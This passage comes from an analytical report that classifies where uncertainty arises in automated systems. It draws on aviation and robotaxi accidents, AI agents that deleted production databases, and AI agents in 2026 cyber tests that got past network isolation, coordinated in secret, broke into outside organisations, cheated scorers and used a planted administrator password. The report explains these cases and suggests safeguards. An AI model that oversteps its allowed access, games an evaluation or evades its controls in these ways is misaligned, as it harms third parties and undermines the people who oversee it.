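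Afterwards the agent wrote an explanation, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints. According to the explanation, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the known facts, but it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's account of panicking.

### The function and the permissions

Permissions determine which operations an agent can carry out, while function uncertainty concerns which of these it will choose and what effects they will have. At PocketOS, nobody could have known that the agent would respond to a mismatched credential by deleting a volume, and another run might have ended differently. Both that choice and its effect on the backups are examples of function uncertainty.

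The token's reach, by contrast, was fixed, and Railway knew what it was. Crane's team misunderstood it, which is a model error. The agent's guess about staging, if it made one, was also a model error.

If the token had been limited to web domains, Railway's servers would have rejected the deletion whatever the agent chose. Making the agent perfectly repeatable would not have been enough, because it could still have deleted the volume with the same token.

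Restricting agents' permissions does not always prevent data loss. In one arm of their experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave agents only the rights that each database's makers recommend for ordinary applications, which usually allow deleting rows but not whole tables. This eliminated the loss of original data on Valkey and Kafka but made almost no difference on four other databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, a third to just over half of the remaining losses came from deletions requested by an instruction that the researchers had hidden in the data. The right to delete rows allowed these deletions as well as legitimate ones.

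The agents also sometimes got around the restrictions. Kaya and colleagues had planted an administrator's password in one of the tables, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. One model used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. The researchers also develop a database tool themselves. All but one of the models they tested had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and commercial coding agents run on far more capable models that may behave differently. But the PocketOS agent, which ran on one of the strongest models of its time, also came across a credential and used it for something its owners had never intended.

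### Dry runs and separate environments

A dry run lists what an operation would do without doing it. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, had a tool that could do this but still lost the platform's production database on 26 February 2026. He gives a detailed timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform uses a state file to record which resources exist, and he had left that file on his old computer, so the agent's first commands started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, saying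 it would be cleaner, and Grigorev agreed because this sounded logical. The command deleted everything listed in the old file, including the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

The first list exposed a problem because a person read it. A dry run of the final command would have listed the production database, but nobody asked for one. A dry run is valid only until the system changes, and here the state file changed between the first list and the final command. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

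Separating test data from production limits what a mistaken command can reach. Grigorev had put both projects in one setup to save $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had suggested keeping them apart. But separation only gives this protection if each set of data needs its own credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, and the token in the unrelated file gave access to both staging and production. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported a later case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

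### Tool labels

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Since 2025 it has let developers label whether each tool is read-only, may destroy something, is idempotent, or interacts with anything outside a closed system. Agent software can use these labels to run read-only tools freely, retry idempotent ones and ask a person before using a destructive one. If a tool has no labels, the software should assume that it may be destructive and is not safe to repeat.

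The labels are hints that the protocol does not check, so its designers warn against relying on labels from untrusted servers. Even accurate labels can be too coarse. Many coding agents have one general tool that runs any command, so a harmless "terraform plan" and a "terraform destroy" would carry the same label.

Labels also apply only to tools that the agent reaches through the protocol. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface, so a label could not have affected it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". The fixed set rules out operations that are not on the list, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

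### Confirmation by a person

A confirmation step needs software outside the model to hold the operation back until somebody approves it, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. Lemkin had given such an instruction. Crane drew the same lesson from his own case. He wrote that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing", according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

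People are also unreliable at approving things. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would do serious damage. The person sees a dangerous request about once every ten days, after approving about 2,000 harmless ones. That repetition leads to the automation complacency that investigators found in the Uber operator at Tempe. Asking only about irreversible operations would cut the number of requests, and including the database name and the number of rows affected would give the person something to check. Grigorev watched his agent propose the destructive command and saw no reason to object, since the proposal did not mention the course platform.

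A delay before deletion becomes final protects data without relying on anyone's judgement in advance. It would have been enough at PocketOS, where customers noticed the loss quickly. Backups that the agent cannot reach give similar protection for longer. In a part of their study without language models, Kaya and colleagues used scripts to apply 22 typical mistakes to four databases. The makers' minimum backup arrangements reversed every loss of protected data. Neither measure helps with an email or a payment that has already gone out. Both also depend on somebody noticing the damage while the old data still exist. That is likely when a whole database disappears, but much less likely when an agent changes a few hundred prices in a large table.

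## Goals or model: AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against outsiders. All three were testing how well agents could attack computer systems and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The uncertainty behind the incidents arose in different places, although they look alike from outside.

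The main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also examined the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
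| Date | 8 to 13 July | April onwards | 25 to 28 July |
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents got round the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt told the agents | To use only the assigned vulnerability | That they were in a simulation without internet access | Nothing explicit about what they must not do online |
| Extent | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
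| Result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at three organisations | Failed attempts, with no known harm |

In each case, the developers had a model of the test network, and each agent had a model of its situation, drawn from its prompt and whatever it came across. The evidence for an agent's model is its recorded reasoning, the text it produced before acting. Saying that an agent "knew" or "believed" something is shorthand for saying that the agent treated it as true in that text. Recorded reasoning is better evidence than the explanations that agents wrote after the Replit and PocketOS deletions, but it may still leave out whatever determined the action.

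### Hugging Face: agents that knew they were out of bounds

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specific vulnerability in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 (22%).

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

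The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. They held back from submitting these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer, the program that marks the tasks, to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI had not included such a check. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

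OpenAI emphasizes a different motive, reporting that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's figures are consistent with both motives. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions or records for about 30. METR's staff did not have time to check these ratings closely.

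The false belief about the scorer helps explain why the agents chose Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to break in. With a correct internal model, they would probably have submitted the flags and received full marks for cheating. An agent with the goal OpenAI intended would have given up on an impossible task, whatever it believed about the scorer. This is the best reason for placing the case mainly under goals.

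The agents' reasoning about the limits of the task supports the same conclusion. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. METR later found that agents often recognised that the break-in was out of scope, and it found none that had concluded it was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". These findings come from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, but METR scanned all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted a human.

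Environment uncertainty also contributed, because the agents used software weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The developers also wrongly assumed that the test network kept the agents isolated. This counts as a model error because somebody in the company had seen agents communicating, so the developers could have corrected the assumption. One internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Responders found similar activity on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after closing some of the gaps.

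The scale of the agents' cooperation was an example of function uncertainty. Agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Fraunhofer lists this kind of emergent behaviour, which is harder to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation developed from training in which models worked together through an official tool.

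The evidence is weakest on how the agents came to behave like this. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model, and had no mandate to study its training. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the transcripts.

### When cheating pays: a small example

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. The flag, for example, is a proxy for skill at exploiting a vulnerability. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what it is supposed to measure.

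Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of them impossible. An honest agent solves 60 and scores 60. A second agent solves the same 60 but gets the flags for the other 40 by a shortcut, so it scores 100. Anyone choosing by score would pick the second agent, even though it is no more skilled than the first.

The incentive to cheat is strongest on impossible tasks. Suppose an undetected cheat scores 1 point, while an honest failure and a detected cheat both score 0. If a cheat goes undetected with probability p, cheating scores p points on average, which is better than an honest failure for any p above 0. The ExploitGym instructions warned agents that they would fail if they used another method, but an agent with an impossible task was going to fail anyway, so the warning gave it no reason to avoid cheating.

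If a detected cheat instead lost c points, the average return from cheating would be

p − (1 − p)c

This is negative when c is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). The penalty has to exceed 0.25 points if the chance of escaping detection is 20%, and 9 points if the chance is 90%. The testers could also award half a point for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, so that cheating has a higher expected score than an honest report only if it works more than half the time. But they would have to know which tasks are impossible, and for ExploitGym they had only estimates.

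OpenAI's figures fit this account. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Difficulty may explain part of this difference, since some unsolved tasks may be hard but possible.

ExploitGym was a test, so its scores did not train the agents. The proxy had already influenced their behaviour during training. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often over one of the runs that produced the research model. The uncertainty in July was in the agents' goal and arose from months of training.

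OpenAI also reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The company changed both at once, so the result does not show which helped.

### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also leave evaluators unsure what they have measured. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts, according to the figures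 in R&D World:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, three cheats and three honest failures. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheats as failures, 57% if it leaves them out and 70% if it counts them as successes. The task is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

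More attempts would narrow the confidence interval but would not settle which rule METR should use for scoring cheats. Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model does the task as instructed. It may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheated might have succeeded honestly. Leaving the cheats out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this discards data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

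### Anthropic: real companies taken for part of an exercise

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent attacks a fictional company's machines to find a hidden flag.

Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, both wrongly thought that the test machines had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Because the prompt said that the agents were in a simulation and offline, the agents took on the developers' false model of the environment. When they reached real companies, they initially treated them as part of the exercise.

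This stretches the rule for separating the model from the environment, because nobody knew that the connection was open. Model uncertainty still seems the better description, because both companies had considered internet access and wrongly recorded it as closed.

The six runs involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it reached | What it did as evidence of a real target appeared |
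|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company whose web address matched the fictional company's name | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | 15 systems that ran harmful code it had published | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| An internal research model, in one run | One company, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

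If a false internal model explains a break-in, correcting that internal model should end the break-in. The research model did stop, so its case belongs under uncertainty in the internal model. Opus 4.7 did not stop in any of its four runs. Anthropic's general explanation is that Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but the detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the runs. The evidence does not show whether Opus 4.7 continued in the other two because of another false assumption or because its goal gave no weight to outsiders.

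Mythos 5 is a clearer case of a false model. Its reasoning included the right rule, that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it misread features of the real internet as signs of a simulation. One was the date, 2026, which presumably looked invented because its training data ended earlier. Anthropic criticises the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish the code, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

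The consequences were partly a matter of function uncertainty. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that checks newly published software, and Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials without targeting it. Publishing code is hard to reverse, and the 15 systems ran the code within about an hour, before the registry's security systems removed it.

The goal was also incomplete, because the prompt set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

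Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This description fits the research model and Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7. Anthropic built the models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and in July it was still arranging for METR to review the transcripts. The newest of the three models behaved best, but each model had a different task, so the runs cannot show that newer models are safer.

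### AISI: internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so its developers were not mistaken about the connection. The agents made 122 attempts at two cyber challenges and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). These actions occurred in 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

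Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, compared with 0.004% for Anthropic's six out of 141,006. The two rates measure different things. AISI counted failed attempts in runs with open access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across every run in which a model could have got online. If AISI's runs were independent, its result would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 14%, and other challenges might produce a different rate. The split of 17 to two doesn't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions, because the split also depends on how many runs each model had.

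The evidence for a goal gap is that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI listed this among five possible contributing factors, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI wanted the agents to solve the challenge without harming outsiders, but the instructions left out the condition about outsiders. This omission may not have caused the behaviour, because OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about which vulnerability to use and still spent days trying to get round it.

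AISI also accepted a large uncertainty about the environment, because nobody can list in advance all the people and organisations that an agent might encounter on the open internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated and that the institute saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". AISI had disabled some of the models' safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how often the public versions would act this way.

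It is unclear from the counts whether the agents believed their targets were real people. The agents' deception does not settle this, because misleading a simulated employee can be legitimate in such an exercise. The case resembles Anthropic's if the agents reasoned about the targets as part of the challenge, and OpenAI's if they reasoned about them as bystanders.

### Missing facts and unwritten wishes

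*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why an agent's designer may be uncertain. Empirical uncertainty is a lack of facts about the world. Specification uncertainty remains even when the designer has the facts, because the designer has not yet spent the time and effort needed to write something down precisely.

The paper uses a Markov decision process, the framework also applied to the delivery robot at the kerb. The starting state and the probabilities of moving between states can be uncertain for either reason. The rewards can be uncertain only for the second reason, because Marklund and colleagues assume that people could specify their own preferences given enough time.

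Marklund and colleagues say that the probabilities in their framework describe what the designer does not know, whereas researchers often use such probabilities to describe what the agent does not know, as in inverse reward design. The two can differ, as they did at OpenAI, where the developers wrongly believed the agents were isolated and the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check their methods.

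One attempt to connect would have shown whether Anthropic's test machines could reach the internet. Staff at Anthropic and AISI never doubted that the agents should leave outsiders alone, but neither organisation had said so in the prompt. This is specification uncertainty, which testing the network would not have reduced. OpenAI's instructions did state which method the agents should use. The gap was in the training rewards, which sometimes favoured agents that ignored such limits.

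The limits are hard to specify. A rule to "stay off other people's systems" might forbid an agent from reading a public web page, opening an account or downloading a program. AISI's tests required some use of the internet, so somebody has to decide whether to allow each of these. Designers also do not always have the answers ready to write down. Airbus's engineers, for example, may have had no settled preference about when an aircraft counts as landed.

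METR's problem with GPT-5.6 Sol is also largely about specification. METR's staff could read the model's reasoning and knew of many attempts to cheat, but they still had to decide what a time horizon should measure when a model breaks the rules.

The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Testers can resolve an empirical question by checking the connection before each run, and a specification question by writing down which systems are in scope. Neither step would have been enough for agents that knew the limits and ignored them. Stopping such agents requires controls that work regardless of their beliefs or goals, such as a network that blocks outside connections. OpenAI had such controls, but its agents got past them through previously unknown weaknesses. The company now recommends several independent barriers, so that an agent would have to defeat them all to get out.

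## What the cases have in common and how well the classification holds

The table below compares the six cases. Each location comes with the particular thing that people did not know.

| Case | Main location | Second location | Who could have known | What reduced the uncertainty or its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Environment: how far the outage would spread | Resources: how long cars would wait for remote staff | Waymo, by multiplying its fleet by a likely rate of requests | Staff can now tell the cars which region has no power |
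| Airliner at Warsaw, 1993 | Goals: what counts as landed | Model: how soon both struts compress | Airbus, from fast landings on a wet runway, though no test could settle the goal | Airbus reportedly changed the logic so that even a light touchdown removes some lift |
| Uber test car at Tempe, 2018 | Model: pedestrians crossing away from a crossing | Functions: how the software would classify a person with a bicycle | Uber's developers, from the operators who often met such pedestrians | Revised software and a lower test speed |
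| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Functions: what repeated trim commands would do | Model: how quickly pilots would respond | Boeing, from a simulator flight with a false sensor reading | A second sensor, one command per event and a limit on total movement |
| AI agents that deleted databases, 2025 and 2026 | Functions: which operation the agent would choose | Model: what an access token allowed | Railway, which knew the token's reach | A 48-hour delay before deletions become final |
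| AI agents that broke out of tests, 2026 | Goals at OpenAI, model at Anthropic | Model at OpenAI, goals at Anthropic | OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages, and anyone at Anthropic who tried the connection | OpenAI recommends several independent barriers, and Anthropic thinks a clear scope would have helped |

The table leaves out AISI's tests because the published counts do not show whether the agents took their targets for real people.

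Every case involves at least two locations of uncertainty, and the Tempe crash involved all five. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the headings are broad and investigators who study almost any accident for long enough will find something under several of them. The cases are also well-documented examples that suit particular headings, so they cannot show how common each location is.

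In most of these cases, somebody already had the missing fact or could have found it with a modest test. Finding it was harder than it looks in hindsight. Boeing's engineers could have run thousands of different simulator flights, and before the crashes they had less reason to pick the one that mattered. Still, another team or company often had the missing knowledge, so it is worth asking who outside the project would know.

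### How far the location narrows the choice of remedy

The classification is useful because knowing where uncertainty arises generally helps engineers choose a remedy. Uncertainty about the environment calls for information about current conditions, and uncertainty about goals calls for a decision by the people who set them. Engineers can correct a model by comparing it with the world, and test a function or restrict what it does. Confusing the locations wastes effort. For example, Airbus could not have determined what counts as landed by taking measurements.

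The actual remedies did not fit the classification neatly. Waymo dealt with uncertainty about the environment partly by correcting its cars' model of it. Boeing made up for a wrong model of pilots by restricting a function. At OpenAI, written instructions did not supply what was missing from the goals.

Some measures limited the harm without resolving the uncertainty, such as Uber's lower test speed, the limit on the 737 MAX's stabilizer and Railway's delay before deletions. These measures reduce speed or convenience, but they do not require anyone to have classified the uncertainty correctly.

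### What a system can report about its own uncertainty

A system can report only the uncertainty it can detect. It can detect a resource problem by measuring the length of a queue, some variation in its functions by repeating an operation, and some errors in its model by comparing predictions with a log. An error in its goals is much harder to detect because everything may happen as the system predicts.

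The earlier examples follow this pattern. The delivery robot's confidence score did not reflect errors in its map and goals, and repeated runs of an AI agent do not reveal the errors it makes every time.

San Francisco was different because the cars did signal their uncertainty, but this helps only if somebody has time to respond, and the requests overwhelmed the staff. A car could signal uncertainty about the junction in front of it, but the most important uncertainty was about how many other cars were requesting help.

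A component may also have an uncertainty that only other components can allow for. Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying uncertainty representation*, give the example of a self-driving car's camera that provides no information about the noise in its images. They still rate the risk as low, because the components that use the images allow for noise. The danger of a missing confidence score therefore depends on whether some other part of the system, or a person, makes up for it.

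### Location and cause

One objection to the classification is that a location identifies a symptom but not its cause. Mäkelburg and colleagues, who compared 17 works on uncertainty, distinguish between the location, which is where in the system someone observes the uncertainty, and the source, which is where it originates. One source can affect several locations, and one location can have several sources.

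The self-driving car also has a program that recognises objects in camera images. The program makes mistakes, which better training data would partly correct. The images may also be poor because the camera is dusty or something blocks its view, and moving the camera might help. Either problem could produce the same wrong label, so an engineer who knows only that the label was wrong cannot tell whether to retrain the program or move the camera.

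On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor affected both the automatic trim and the cockpit alerts. At Tempe, by contrast, one wrong path prediction had at least two sources. The system did not assign the pedestrian the goal of crossing the road, and it discarded her tracking history.

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence. It surveyed 186 studies of systems in which software monitors and controls physical equipment, and recorded the kinds of uncertainty in each study separately from the sources. Uncertainty about safety or specification appeared in 89 studies, but only 30 studies traced any uncertainty to requirements, specifications or testing. So in at least 59 of the 89, every recorded source was something else, such as the weather or a faulty sensor. Different authors coded the kinds and the sources, so differences in coding may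 explain part of the gap.

The schemes also use the word "location" differently. Mäkelburg and colleagues list the model, resources, goals, environment and managed system as the main sources of uncertainty. They take these from the 2017 framework by Mahdavi-Hezavehi and colleagues, which calls them locations, as Fraunhofer does. Mäkelburg and colleagues instead use "location" for parts and stages of modelling, such as inputs, parameters, analysis and decision-making. An item that Fraunhofer calls a location can therefore be a source in their scheme.

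Asking three separate questions about each case removes most of the confusion:

| Case | Where did the trouble show? | What was the missing knowledge about? | Why was it missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Cars stood in the road waiting for an answer | The extent of the outage | No outage had yet affected so many driverless cars, and Waymo had designed its checks for a smaller fleet |
| Warsaw | The spoilers and reversers stayed locked | What counts as landed | No sensor detects a landing as such, so engineers had to choose a substitute |
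| Tempe | The car braked too late | Where pedestrians cross | The design left such pedestrians out, and weak oversight did not catch the omission |
| 737 MAX | The stabilizer kept moving nose-down | The effect of repeated commands | Boeing had tested single movements without a false sensor reading |

The answer to the middle question determines the Fraunhofer heading. This heading does not explain an accident, so the objection is right on that point. If Uber had corrected only its path prediction, it would have kept the management that allowed the error. Early in an investigation, however, engineers often know what they missed but not why, and they may have to make the machine safe before they know the full history. They can record the location first and add the source once they find it.

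### Uncertainties that combine

Another objection is that the classification encourages engineers to treat uncertainties one at a time. Cámara and colleagues argue that most existing methods already do this, although uncertainties often combine in unexpected ways.

One of their examples is the news website that starts an extra server when its response time passes a limit. Its sensor is slightly inaccurate, which is function uncertainty. Its internal model stores response times only in coarse steps of 200 milliseconds, which is model uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 950 milliseconds and the true response time is 880 (both numbers are invented).

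| What goes wrong | Value that the controller uses | Does it start a server? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 880 ms | No |
| The sensor reads 40 ms too high | 920 ms | No |
| The model rounds to the nearest 200 ms | 800 ms | No |
| Both | 1,000 ms | Yes, although the site does not need one |

The inaccurate reading of 920 rounds up to 1,000, while the true value would have rounded down. An engineer who tested the sensor and the rounding separately would have found nothing wrong with either. The same two errors can prevent a necessary response. If the limit is 850, the true value 920 and the reading 880, the stored value is 800 and the controller does nothing. With only one of the errors, the decision would still have been correct.

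Cámara and colleagues suggest storing each number with its uncertainty, so that a comparison gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The controller can then ignore a result that is too doubtful. They combine the two uncertainties by multiplying the confidence in each, which assumes that the errors are independent. Engineers would need to check that assumption here, because the size and direction of the rounding error depend on the reading.

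Uncertain goals can combine with uncertain measurements too. The website scores each possible response for performance and cost, with weights for the owners' priorities. The owners may be unsure of the weights, and the measurements are imprecise. Suppose one response scores 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another scores 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of

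√(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36

The first response then has only about a 55% chance of being better. Cámara and colleagues would choose the second because its score is less uncertain. This choice is reasonable for cautious owners, but it gives up a slightly higher average score, so it is itself a decision about goals.

The total effect of two errors can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In another version of the example, sensor error delays the request for a new server, and the server takes an unpredictable time to start. Cámara and colleagues measure the damage by adding up, over time, the gap between the site's performance score and what it should be. If one error raises the score by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, each does damage alone, but together they cancel out. If both errors change the response time in the same direction and the score heavily penalizes slow pages, the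 combined damage can exceed the sum.

The accidents involved similar combinations, such as the changes of class and the discarded tracking history at Tempe.

Adding a separate safety margin for every uncertainty is not a good answer either, because the margins can compound. Cámara and colleagues describe an indoor robot that may become so cautious about obstacles, its camera and its other sensors that it fails to do its job. If a robot slows by 20% for each of four uncertainties, it travels at 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its normal speed.

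A short list of locations can help engineers look for combinations of uncertainties. Five locations make ten pairs, or 15 if two uncertainties in the same location also count, as with the sensor error and the server delay. A team could discuss all 15. The table of more specific sources that Cámara and colleagues reproduce has 23 entries, which make 253 pairs. Discussing only pairs of locations would still miss some combinations of three, such as the blackout, the confirmation rule and the staff shortage in San Francisco.

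Few researchers seem to make such combinations their main interest. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, reports on a 2023 seminar in Bertinoro, Italy, attended by 30 specialists in uncertainty and self-adaptive systems. Of the 29 who described their interests beforehand, 15 mentioned reducing the effects of uncertainty and only three mentioned how uncertainties spread or interact. The question was open-ended, so participants who left interaction out may still have thought it important. The organisers made it one of the five topics for group work.

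### Whether two analysts would agree

A classification is less useful if two competent people put the same case under different headings. There is some reason to expect this. Mäkelburg and colleagues found nine definitions of the location of uncertainty, with 26 locations between them. Fifteen of these had different names, and 24 differed in meaning. They call this a "jungle of terminology" and replace it with a single definition and ten locations. Their finding shows that frameworks differ in their headings, but not how often two people using the same framework would classify a case differently.

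Experts have also disagreed about the cases themselves. For example, American and Ethiopian investigators gave different weight to the 737 MAX's design and its crew. Neither group used the Fraunhofer list, so a shared set of rules might have reduced their disagreement.

The rules for doubtful cases settle some disagreements, but the rule for separating the model from the environment depends on who knew what. People often dispute this after an accident, as Waymo and San Francisco's transport agency did.

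Researchers could test agreement by having two analysts sort the same incidents without consulting each other. The share of matching answers is not enough, because some will match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 50 incidents and agree on 35, or 70%. Each puts 40% of the incidents under functions, 20% under the model, 20% under the environment, 10% under goals and 10% under resources. The agreement expected by chance is

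0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26

Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. Six cases are far too few for such a test. If two analysts agreed on five of the six, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

Testing whether the analysts recommend the same remedy would also be useful, because some disagreements about headings make little difference. An analyst who puts the San Francisco case under the environment and one who puts it under the model would both want the cars to be notified of a blackout. A disagreement about the OpenAI case would matter more, because correcting the agents' beliefs would not correct their goal.

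### The same cases under other classifications

Other classifications use different criteria. Gansch and Adee classify uncertainty by the kind of knowledge that is missing. To the aleatory and epistemic kinds they add ontological uncertainty, for cases in which the model leaves something out altogether. According to Mäkelburg and colleagues, Ramirez and colleagues list 26 sources of uncertainty by whether they arise in the requirements, in the design or at run time. Burton distinguishes between uncertainty about what counts as safe behaviour (specification), how the system will perform (technical) and whether the evidence for its safety is good enough (assurance).

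The two cases below could fit these schemes in other ways, but the placements show what each scheme brings out.

| Classification | Robotaxis in San Francisco | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer, by location | Environment, then resources | Functions, then model |
| Gansch and Adee, by kind of missing knowledge | Epistemic for the size of an outage, and ontological for the queue if nobody had considered it | Ontological, because the hazard tests left out repeated commands |
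| Ramirez and colleagues, by phase | Requirements for the missing fallback, and run time for the extent of the outage | Design, when Boeing enlarged the function and reused earlier results |
| Burton, by task | Specification, because the cars needed a rule for long waits | Assurance, because the evidence covered only single commands |

Each scheme suggests a different next step. Boeing's engineers would examine what the trim function does if they used the Fraunhofer headings, and the evidence if they used Burton's. Burton's would have been more useful in 2016, when the question was whether old test results still applied to the enlarged function. In San Francisco, the word "epistemic" suggests collecting data on outages, but more outage data would not have revealed the queue to someone who had never thought of it.

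Gansch and Adee also divide the remedies into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. Uber's lower test speed and restricted route prevented some difficult situations. Counting cars at the kerb removes uncertainty about the traffic. The second sensor on the 737 MAX lets the aircraft tolerate a false reading, and the rule of three is a simple way to forecast how much risk may remain. The Fraunhofer headings do not separate reducing an uncertainty from tolerating it, so engineers could usefully combine the two schemes.

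Classifying uncertainty by phase is difficult because many cases, including the San Francisco one, span more than one phase. Khan and colleagues could assign 185 studies to a stage of the system's life. The uncertainty arose in operation in 91 of them, during development or testing in 35, and during both in 59, or nearly a third. The cases here similarly do not each belong to a single location.

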